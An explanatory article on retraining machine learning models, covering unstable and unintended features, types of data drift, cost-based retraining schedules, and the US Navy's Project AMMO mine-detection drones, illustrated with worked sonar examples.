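# Retraining machine learning systems: the benefit of adapting to change and the risk of features their designers do not understand

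## What it means for a model to adapt and to rely on a feature

Retraining means fitting a machine learning model again on newer data after people have started using it. A machine learning model is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a sonar image, a sentence) into an output (a label, a number, a reply) using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers retrain models because the world keeps changing. For example, hospitals buy new scanners, spammers reword their messages, and slang goes out of date. Retraining can restore lost accuracy, but it can also change what the model bases its answers on, and the engineers may not know what the new basis is.

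In an invented example, a navy wants a model that marks mines in sonar images of the seabed. Its designers intend it to recognise mines by their shape. They train it on images from one bay where divers have checked every object. Most of the mines in that bay happen to lie on smooth mud, while most of the rocks and lost fishing gear lie on rippled sand. The finished model uses both the shape of the object and the texture of the seabed.

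### How training sets the rules

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and the program follows them until its developers change them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of an online shop, where a rule adds an entry to a table when a customer puts an item in the cart. This approach only works if somebody can state the rule, which nobody can do for recognising a spoken wake word such as "Alexa". A microphone delivers about 44,000 measurements a second, and there is no known formula for working out from them whether the word was spoken. But people can recognise the word when they hear it, so they can collect and label recordings, then use a learning algorithm to find parameter values that reproduce the labels.

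Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$, $y$ for the correct answer, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Given $n$ labelled examples, training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Usually, the computer works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

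The designers choose the examples, the loss and the general form of $f$, and training determines the rule. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. In older practice, developers wrote code that computed chosen quantities from the raw data, such as the length of an echo, and the model used only those, so somebody could at least list its inputs. Deep networks instead compute their own quantities from the raw pixels.

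The loss formula has no term for shape. On images from the bay, a rule that uses both texture and shape makes fewer mistakes than one that uses shape alone, so its average loss is lower and training moves the model towards it. A programmer who found this fault in hand-written software could look for the line responsible and delete it. The sonar model has no such line linking mud to mines, because the dependence lies in the combined effect of a great many parameters.

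### Features, core and unstable

A *feature* is any property of the input, or any pattern computed from it, on which a model's output depends. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) treat a feature as a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as how furry an image is. The function need not match anything a person would notice. They altered photographs by amounts too small to see until a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class and trained a new model on the results. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new model still did well on ordinary test photographs, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the class. However, the training and test photographs came from the same source, so the experiment does not show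 whether such patterns would also predict the class in photographs from other sources.

An *unintended feature* is one the model relies on although its designers did not mean it to. It may be harmful, harmless or useful. A *core feature* has the same relation to the correct answer in every environment where people use the system. An *unstable feature* predicts the correct answer in some environments or periods but not in others; many papers call it a spurious feature. *Shortcut learning* is reliance on an unstable feature that works on the training data but fails in use.

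Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of a network relying on an unintended feature in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use their position. A network that used shape or counted white pixels would also have scored well on the first test, since the moons were smaller than the stars, so testing on images arranged like the training set cannot show which of these rules a network has learned.

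Researchers have not settled on one formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. A clear one comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Split the input into a core part $c$ and an unstable part $u$. In terms of probabilities, their condition is

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c, u) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c, u) = P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid c)$$

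In training, the unstable feature gives some information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives, but in deployment it does not.

A made-up example shows the consequence. Suppose a blurred sonar outline, judged by shape alone, has a 50% chance of being a mine. In the training bay, these outlines appear equally often on mud and sand, but 80% of those on mud are mines, compared with 20% on sand. In the next bay, the figure is 50% on both. A model that uses seabed texture classifies 80% of the blurred outlines correctly in the first bay, against 50% for a model that uses only shape, so it looks better. In the second bay it is no more accurate than the shape-only model, yet it still gives every blurred outline on sand a 20% chance of being a mine. The shape-only model would give 50%, so the operator would know to look again.

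The definition describes a limiting case. In practice the relation may only weaken, or it may reverse. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows that show green pasture 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. They count the link between cow and green as spurious because its strength varies. In their smallest worked example, a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the answer $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and an after-effect $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone by least squares gives a coefficient of 1, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. Using both quantities gives coefficients of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which change with $\sigma^2$ and so with the environment. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, the coefficient is about 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$, so the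 fit relies mostly on the quantity whose relation to $Y$ is unstable. It is the best fit to its own data, but it predicts poorly wherever something cuts the link between $X_2$ and $Y$.

Engineers therefore cannot detect unstable relations in a single pool of data. When they mix and shuffle examples from several environments, as is common practice, they throw away the information about which relations vary between them.

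### Why "unintended" and "unstable" are different properties

Whether a feature is intended depends on its designers' purpose, and whether it is stable depends on the world. In the sonar case, the seabed texture is unintended and unstable, while the shape is intended and stable. Suppose the designers also feed in the water depth because every mine in the bay lay at about twenty metres. Depth is intended but unstable, and it misleads the model when the next minefield lies deeper. The model might also use the length of the acoustic shadow behind an object, which nobody had thought of. That feature is unintended but stable, because for a given position of the sonar, geometry ties the shadow's length to the object's height on any flat seabed, so the designers would do well to keep it.

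Bell and Wang give a similar example outside sonar. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but a model could still use the brightness to predict the tide's range fairly well.

Researchers often treat the two properties as one. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers to see what researchers meant by a "spurious" correlation. In 126 papers it meant a correlation that fails to carry over to new data, in 104 one that is irrelevant to the task, in 80 one that does social or ethical harm, and in 53 one that a person would not use (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 used the word in its statistical sense, which concerns cause and effect. Readers therefore have to check whether "spurious feature" in a given paper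 means unstable, unintended or something else.

Both properties are also relative. Whether a feature is intended depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that the background of a bird photograph is a nuisance if the model should sort birds by their bodies, and the relevant feature if it should sort them by habitat. Similarly, seabed texture is the intended feature for a model that maps sediment. Whether a feature is stable depends on the range of environments considered. According to Bell and Wang, researchers rarely specify this range, although no function can work in all conceivable environments. Shape is a core feature for the bays this navy plans to search, but it would stop being one if somebody began to lay mines disguised as rocks.

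Using context isn't always harmful either, and people do it too. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, treats a background feature as harmful when it can trigger an answer by itself, with no object in the picture. For the sonar, that would mean raising an alarm over empty mud.

### Three kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Staleness* is the performance a model has lost to drift since it was trained. The joint probability of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)P(x) = P(x \mid y)P(y)$, and the standard names for types of drift depend on which factor changes.

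In *covariate shift*, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a voice assistant trained on adults starts to receive children's speech, but the words keep their meanings. Or the sonar boat moves to a bay with a gravel bottom, and the model receives backgrounds that were not in its training data.

In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers, $P(y)$, changes, but each answer still produces the same kinds of input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses the example of a pneumonia epidemic. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of everybody else does (again invented figures). If 1% of people have pneumonia, the probability that someone with a cough has it is about 7%. If 10% have it, the probability rises to 47%, even though the same share of pneumonia patients cough. In the sonar example,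 label shift would follow a night of heavy minelaying, which makes mines more common without changing their echoes.

In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Near the sonar boat, fishermen start mooring to steel drums filled with concrete, so a sonar outline that used to indicate a mine is now often a mooring.

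The categories overlap. Label shift also alters $P(y \mid x)$, as the cough example shows, which is why some authors reserve "concept drift" for cases where the label frequencies have stayed the same. In the earlier example, the move between bays, from 80% to 50% on mud, changes the relation between image and answer even though mines look the same. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) remark in *Drift Happens* that the three kinds seldom occur alone. They also differ in pace. A storm can rearrange the sand overnight, while silt can take years to spread across a bay.

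### Ways of adapting, from slow to fast

The slowest remedy is periodic retraining from scratch. Every few weeks or months, engineers discard the old parameters and fit new ones on either the full archive or a window of recent data. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) notes that frequent retraining on all the data ever received can require an impractical amount of computing and storage. A shorter window needs less of both and follows change more closely, but it leaves less past data to keep the model stable. Replacing the model in service with the retrained version is called an *update*.

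*Fine-tuning* starts from the current parameters and continues training on a smaller set of new examples, often within hours. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) finds that the term is used loosely, for changing all the parameters, changing some while the rest stay frozen, or training small added modules. A network that trains only on new data can lose abilities it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. For example, the sonar model may get worse on mud after being fine-tuned on gravel.

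*Online learning* goes example by example. When a diver reports on one object, the parameters move at once, by a step of size $\eta$ against the slope of the loss on that example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_t),\, y_t\big)$$

Adaptation at the time of use is faster still and usually does not change the parameters. The new information goes in with the input, as instructions, worked examples or documents from a searchable store. A sonar model built to accept examples could receive a dozen checked images of this morning's seabed along with the image to be analysed. The effect lasts for one request or, if the information is kept in a store, for as long as somebody maintains it.

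*Reinforcement learning* from users can run in slow batches or almost continuously. It differs from other retraining methods in that it learns from users' reactions rather than from correct answers. The system turns those reactions into a score, the *reward signal*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For example, if sonar operators confirm some alarms and dismiss others, a model can train on their clicks. It then adapts to what operators accept, which closely but imperfectly matches whether a mine is present.

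Whichever method the navy picks, neither a loss nor a reward separates the features its designers want from the ones they would reject. Some evidence suggests that the features that improve accuracy most also stop working soonest. Holzinger and Colletti compared many kinds of network on three dated collections, one of them school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The networks that relied on sharp local detail were the most accurate within the training period and lost accuracy fastest after it. The evidence for the role of particular features comes partly from saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect an output, so it is less firm than the accuracy figures.

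When the boat reaches the gravel bay, retraining lets the model learn how a mine looks against gravel. If the mines there happen to lie among patches of weed, the same training can also teach it to treat weed as a sign of a mine, and the average loss falls for both reasons. The flexibility that lets the model adapt to a new seabed also lets it rely on the weed's texture. Anyone who retrains a model has to ask how to keep that flexibility while finding out, and limiting, what else the model has learned.

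## What retraining recovers when the environment changes, and when it pays

It makes sense to retrain a stale model when the accuracy recovered is worth more than the resources the update takes, and both vary widely. Researchers have found some models that stayed accurate for years without updates, and others that failed after performing well for their first year.

### How a fixed model loses accuracy

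In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the model off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributes the false alerts to changes in the hospital's patients. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* adds that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Presumably many feverish patients now had the virus and no bacterial infection, so fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than before.

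Drift explains only part of the model's trouble. Researchers found that its total alerts rose by 43%, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. They thought the model might have flagged a larger share of patients because cancelled elective operations left sicker patients on the wards, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The model had also done poorly before the pandemic, missing two-thirds of the sepsis cases in almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, as DHInsights reports. Because the hospital withdrew the model instead of retraining it, the case doesn't show how much performance newer data would have restored.

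Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for slower decay. They took 32 dated collections of records on hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather, and left out any with sudden jumps. To each collection they fitted four standard kinds of model, all of which predicted well at the start. They then imitated deployment by picking a random date $t_0$, training on the year before it and testing on data from $\Delta t$ days later. Their measure of ageing was the ratio of the two mean squared errors:

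$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + \Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

A value of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled since training. After 20,000 such trials, the researchers reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and collection. That figure includes both mild, gradual decline and sudden collapse, so it measures how common ageing is but not how severe.

Models degraded differently even on the same data. On one weather collection, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then rapidly got worse, while a simple linear model remained accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain such failures, and that engineers should not use it alone to trigger retraining. A more modest interpretation is that drift harms a model only when it changes something the model relies on, and the two models relied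 on different things. Under either interpretation, engineers cannot tell whether a model has become less accurate by monitoring only the incoming data.

A retrained model can apparently regain its old accuracy while using its features differently. As a side result, they found that when they refitted a model of waiting times on successive three-month windows, the patient's age raised the prediction in some windows, lowered it in others, and sometimes had no effect. The effect of gender varied in the same way.

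*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy retraining recovers. In one task, a model that predicted whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall was right about 66% of the time if it was never retrained. When the retraining cost was set low, the best schedule chosen in hindsight raised the average to 83%, with between five and six retrainings over eight periods (a number inferred from the reported costs). The researchers' own method, which had to forecast, reached 75%. Retraining therefore recovered a lot here, but about half of the possible gain depended on choosing the right moments.

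### Project AMMO

The most fully reported operational case is the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). The Navy's underwater drones carry sonar, and models on board pick out objects that might be mines. Sailors review the images, but they no longer have to go through most of the footage to tell explosives from fish traps. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that sandy, rocky and debris-strewn seafloors pose different recognition problems, and that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. A model moved between such places often needs to be retrained quickly.

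Updates used to be slow for reasons that had little to do with machine learning. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) cites Doug Beck, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. He said operators used to pull the software out of a drone and mail it to engineers, who sent it back about six months later.

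In the autumn of 2022, the unit hired five companies to build tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models (Edwards, *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*). Other contractors, including Northrop Grumman and SeeByte, continued to develop the recognition models. The Navy tested the whole process in an exercise in the autumn of 2023, in which its teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the drone operators. According to the Defense Innovation Unit, the tools cut the time for an update by 97%. A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, which agrees with the six days Beck gave for an exercise with Australian forces. Much of the time saved seems to come from logistics, because the drones can now receive a new model by radio when they surface and crews don't need to lift them out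 of the water.

The Navy has since put more money into the work. The first contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, April 2025) reported an award to Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, and said that the project was expanding beyond mines. A year later, the Navy awarded a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Reuters, May 2026) connected that contract with the hunt for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

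Several of the most striking figures come from the vendor, Domino Data Lab, which has claimed to cut deployment time from six months to two weeks and retraining time from twelve months to two weeks. Its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports six days for both. The company's chief operating officer also told Stone that, in a hypothetical case, drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. A Navy spokesman did not immediately comment. Government officials have given similar figures for the update cycle, so the vendor is not the only source for the fall from months to days, although those officials were describing their own project.

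None of these numbers measures how well the drones find mines. Officials say that the technology has halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions are two days shorter with ten fewer sailors, but a faster search can still miss more mines. Measuring detection accuracy requires at least the share of mines that the system recognises and the rate of false alarms. In a separate call for proposals on mines resting on the seabed, the Defense Innovation Unit prefers at least a 60% probability of correct classification and at most a 40% probability of a false alarm. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a research call for small businesses, measures progress by whether false alarms on complicated seabeds fall towards the level required on simple ones. Neither Bloomberg nor Stone gives such figures for AMMO. To judge how much a six-day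 update improves detection, one would want them from before and after the update, on both the new seabed and the old.

Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* summarises a Financial Times account of a four-month operation in which sonar drones searched for suspicious objects, and divers or other robotic craft could then destroy them. By September 2026, shipping executives were confident that the southern route was clear. But a clear route does not show how many objects the models misjudged, or whether a model six months out of date would have done worse.

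CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. The models run on cheap chips inside the drones, and developers can retrain them quickly as the fighting changes. The data come from a company's own battlefield operations, social media or a filtered part of the defence ministry's collection. CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 km, up from 300 metres, but better optics and software may account for the increase as much as retraining does. CSIS also warns that recognition models need a continuous supply of new battlefield data because the other side keeps changing its camouflage and decoys.

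### How much past data to use

A team that can retrain in days still has to decide how far back its training data should go. A model trained only on this week's examples will fit noise in a small sample, but adding several years of older examples will make it fit some patterns that no longer hold.

Learning theorists have put this trade-off into a formula. Let $n$ be the number of most recent examples used for training, $d$ the complexity of the family of rules that the model can choose from, and $D$ the most that the data can drift between one example and the next. Up to constant factors,

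$$\text{error}(n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + nD$$

The error here is the error on today's data beyond what the best rule in the family would make. Its first term comes from the limited sample and shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from drift, because the distribution may have moved by $nD$ since an example $n$ steps old was drawn. For classifiers with two possible answers, $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of answers.

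The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\; n^{-3/2} + D = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{d}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $d = 100$ and $D = 0.000001$, the best window holds about 29,000 examples and the error is about 0.09. If drift is ten times as fast, the window shrinks to about 6,300 examples and the error rises to about 0.19. The formula leaves out constants, so only the proportions carry over to a real system. At the best window, the error grows with the cube root of drift, so ten times the drift roughly doubles the error.

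A small model can suit a changing battlefield partly because it needs less history, so it can discard old data sooner. At the slower rate of drift, reducing $d$ from 100 to 10 lowers the best window from about 29,000 examples to 13,600 and the extra error from 0.09 to 0.04. However, the best rule in a small family may be worse than the best rule in a large one, and the formula does not include that difference.

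Collecting data faster also helps. Suppose 1,000 examples arrive each day, so the window of 29,000 covers 29 days. If 10,000 arrive each day and the world changes at the same rate, drift per example falls to a tenth. The best window then holds about 136,000 examples but covers only two weeks, and the error falls by more than half. For a navy, this may be as good a reason to bring drone recordings home quickly as faster updates are.

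*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces the result back to work by Helmbold and Long in 1991 and Bartlett in 1992. By 1998, Long had shown that a learner could achieve an error of order $(dD)^{1/3}$, which is the best possible rate. Mohri and Muñoz Medina extended the analysis to many other families of models in 2012. All of this work required knowing a limit on the drift in advance, which is a drawback in practice.

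Mazzetto and Upfal removed that requirement. Their algorithm starts with the most recent example and repeatedly doubles the window. Before each doubling, it compares the last $r$ examples with the last $2r$ and finds which rule in the family has the largest difference in average result between the two sets. The window doubles if that difference is small enough to be chance; otherwise the data must have drifted, and the algorithm stops. They prove that, with high probability, the error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, although the algorithm never estimates the drift.

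The constant in the proof is large, and the method requires searching the whole family of rules for the one that differs most. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for binary classification and linear regression. Engineers with a deep network would more likely train on several windows and test each version on the newest examples, held out from training. The theory also assumes one unbroken stretch of recent data. Where conditions are seasonal, last winter's records may be more useful this winter than September's, and a team might do better to choose old data by how closely it resembles the present.

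### When to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as the first of every month, so that staff and testers can plan for each new version. But the schedule doesn't adjust to what has happened since the last update, so the team pays for retraining even when little has changed and may wait weeks to retrain after a sudden change.

A *drift alarm* triggers retraining when the data change. One long-established alarm, ADWIN, uses a statistical test to detect shifts in the distribution of incoming data. In the version that Regol and colleagues tested, it monitors how often each answer occurs. This kind of alarm can miss concept drift. In the sonar example, if the mine-like mooring drums replaced other harmless objects, mines would be as common as before, but the model would make many more mistakes. Other alarms catch such cases by monitoring the model's errors directly,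 but they require correct answers, which take time to get because divers have to check the objects.

A more basic difficulty is that a statistical test has no information about money. It estimates whether the data have changed, and a change can be real without being worth the price of a new model. To include the price, Regol and colleagues write the total cost over $T$ periods as

$$C = eN\left(\alpha k + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{r(t),\,t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

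Here $k$ is the number of retrainings, $c$ the cost of each, $N$ the number of predictions in a period and $e$ the cost of a wrong prediction. The term $p_{r(t),t}$ is the share of predictions in period $t$ that the latest available model, which dates from period $r(t)$, gets wrong. The ratio $\alpha$ compares the two kinds of cost, so at $\alpha = 0.9$ one retraining costs as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong.

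The results on the electricity data show how each policy performs when the cost of retraining is high and when it is low. Total costs are in units of $eN$, and lower is better.

| Policy | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Cost forecast | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| ADWIN alarm, 5% threshold | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
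| Fixed interval chosen from past data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |

The alarm triggered one retraining on average at both prices, because its test does not depend on the price. At the higher price, that retraining should not have happened, since it cost 0.9 and avoided errors worth only about 0.3. At the lower price, the alarm triggered too few retrainings. Engineers can adjust an alarm's sensitivity by changing its threshold, but they do not know in advance which threshold suits a given price.

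The forecasting method uses a short record of how the accuracy of earlier models changed over time, covering about seven past periods in the main experiments. A linear regression predicts the accuracy of a model trained in period $i$ and used in period $j$ from the two dates, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted. The method puts a probability distribution around each prediction and adds up the possible future costs of retraining now and of keeping the old model. It then chooses the option whose total cost is lower at the 95th percentile, to limit the cost if things go poorly, and repeats the comparison in the next period.

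Across a range of prices, this forecast had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. An older cost-based method called CARA did slightly better on flight delays, and the two were almost level on a set of possibly fake restaurant reviews. The largest gain came on wildlife photographs. The forecast still performed well when the researchers gave it a wrong value of $\alpha$, which is useful because few organisations could state theirs precisely. However, it depends on the future resembling the recorded past. A hospital's record of how its models' performance changed before 2020 would have been a poor guide to April 2020. A sensible team might use forecasts to plan for gradual decline and an alarm to detect sudden changes.

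Regol and colleagues also derive a quick check on whether retraining is worth considering at all. Suppose that making a model one period newer never changes its error rate by more than $L$. Then the best schedule contains at most

$$T - \sqrt{\alpha / L}$$

retrainings. Over twelve months, with $L = 0.005$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is two. If the price doubles to $\alpha = 1$, the limit falls below zero and the team should keep its model. The limit is generous, so the best number may be well under it.

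### How often to retrain once it is cheap

For a model that ages steadily, a short calculation gives the best interval. Suppose each update costs $c$ and brings the losses from staleness back to zero, after which they grow by $g$ dollars a day each day. On day 10 the stale model loses $10g$. Over an interval of $\tau$ days, the losses add up to $g\tau^2/2$, so the average daily cost is

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{g\tau}{2}$$

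which is lowest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g}}$$

With $c$ = \$5,000 and $g$ = \$50, the best retraining interval is 14 days. If better tools cut the cost of an update to \$50, the best interval drops to 1.4 days and the average daily cost falls from about \$707 to \$71. By this calculation, cheap retraining strongly favors retraining often.

Any delay before an update reaches users adds to the loss, however often the team retrains. If a new model is $\lambda$ days out of date when it arrives, the team loses a further $g\lambda$ every day. If $g$ is \$50, a 180-day delay adds \$9,000 a day and a six-day delay adds \$300. A navy that rarely updates its models could therefore still gain a great deal from a faster pipeline.

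So far the calculation treats every update as an improvement. In fact an update can do damage, for example when the new data contain a misleading pattern or the new model fails on cases that the old one handled. Let $h$ be the expected harm per update, meaning the probability of a bad one multiplied by what it costs before somebody notices and repairs it. If one update in a hundred causes \$500,000 of damage, $h$ is \$5,000. The best interval becomes

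$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(c+h)}{g}}$$

At the old price of \$5,000 an update, this gives 20 days. At the new price of \$50 it gives 14.2 days, and even if retraining were free it would give 14.1. The hundredfold fall in price now shortens the interval by less than a third, compared with a factor of ten when harm was left out. Once $c$ is small compared with $h$, the sensible interval depends mainly on the harm.

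A team that ignores $h$ and updates every 1.4 days, as the first formula recommends, would lose about \$3,600 a day on average once the harm is counted, against about \$710 at the better interval. Its accounts might look healthy for months, because it pays \$50 for every update but \$500,000 only rarely. The maker of the coding assistant Cursor can release updates every five hours, and at intervals that short the average loss depends almost entirely on $h$.

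Spending more on each update can make it worthwhile to update more often. For example, a test that costs \$1,000 and prevents half of the expected harm would raise $c$ from \$50 to \$1,050 and lower $h$ from \$5,000 to \$2,500, so their sum would fall from \$5,050 to \$3,550. The best interval would shorten from 14 days to 12, and the daily cost would fall from about \$710 to \$600.

The calculation assumes that each release carries the same risk, however little has changed since the last one. If the risk came entirely from the new data, in proportion to their amount, splitting a month's data into many small updates would leave the total harm the same, and $h$ would not affect the choice of interval. Real updates probably lie between these extremes. The calculation also assumes that losses grow steadily, but Vela and colleagues saw some models fail abruptly after performing well for a year.

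The harm $h$ is much harder to estimate than $c$ or $g$. A team can calculate $c$ from its invoices and estimate $g$ by testing old models on new data. To estimate $h$, it has to know what else a model might learn from the new examples, and it cannot determine that from an average accuracy score.

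## How training picks up features nobody intended

Before a team can estimate the harm an update might do, it has to understand how a model comes to rely on an unintended feature, such as weed in a gravel bay. Such a feature often reduces mistakes on the training examples faster than the feature the model's designers intended. Even a model with only two weights can show this. Deep networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, sometimes even when a more complicated pattern would be more accurate.

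### A model with two weights

Suppose half of the objects in the gravel bay are mines (all figures are invented). An object's shape on sonar agrees with the correct answer 80% of the time, and the presence or absence of weed agrees with it 95% of the time. Given the correct answer, the two are independent, so a misleading shape doesn't make misleading weed any more likely. Shape is the core feature and would be right 80% of the time in any bay, while weed is an unstable cue.

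Let $y$ be $+1$ for a mine and $-1$ for a harmless object. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the shape looks like a mine's and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $u$ be $+1$ if there is weed and $-1$ if there is none. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{mine}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c c + w_u u)}}$$

Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Let $r$ be the remaining error on an object, meaning 1 minus that probability. With a learning rate of 1, each step of training changes the weights by

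$$\Delta w_c = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,y\,c\,], \qquad \Delta w_u = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,y\,u\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The product $yc$ is $+1$ when the shape agrees with the correct answer and $-1$ when it doesn't, so its average is $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.6$. For the weed the average is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Both weights start at zero, which means that the model gives every object a 50% chance of being a mine and $r$ is 0.5 throughout. The first step therefore adds 0.30 to the weight on shape and 0.45 to the weight on weed. From then on, the model follows the weed whenever the two disagree.

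The second step adds 0.17 and 0.30, so the weed's lead grows. The weights settle at the log-odds of each feature being right:

$$w_c = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39, \qquad w_u = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

These weights are correct for this bay. The model gives a mine-shaped object on bare gravel a 17% chance of being a mine, and 17% of such objects in the bay are mines. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as a model that uses only weed, because shape can change the model's confidence but never its answer. If weed grows at random in the next bay, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used only shape would still be right 80% of the time.

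The calculation also shows why the core feature is slow to catch up. Suppose the model has already fitted the weed, with a weight of 2.94, but has not yet used shape at all. The remaining error is then 0.05 on the 95% of objects where the weed is right, and 0.95 on the other 5%. On average that comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

The next step adds only $0.095 \times 0.6 = 0.057$ to the weight on shape, less than a fifth of what a step added at the start. Half of this increase comes from the one object in twenty for which the weed is a wrong predictor. If the weed were a correct predictor 99% of the time, the step would add about 0.012.

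In this small model, shape does reach its proper weight if training lasts long enough, because the loss has a single lowest point and every small step leads towards it. Training a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the proper weights, however long it lasts.

### Why networks learn simple features first

The weed was the more accurate feature in its bay, so a preference for it made sense on the training data. Neural networks can also favour a feature that is no more accurate than the others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on datasets in which every feature, simple or complex, predicted the class perfectly, then scrambled some of the features in the test data. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when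 all the complex features were scrambled, but dropped to about 0.5 when only the simplest one was. Networks of several designs had ignored every feature except the simplest.

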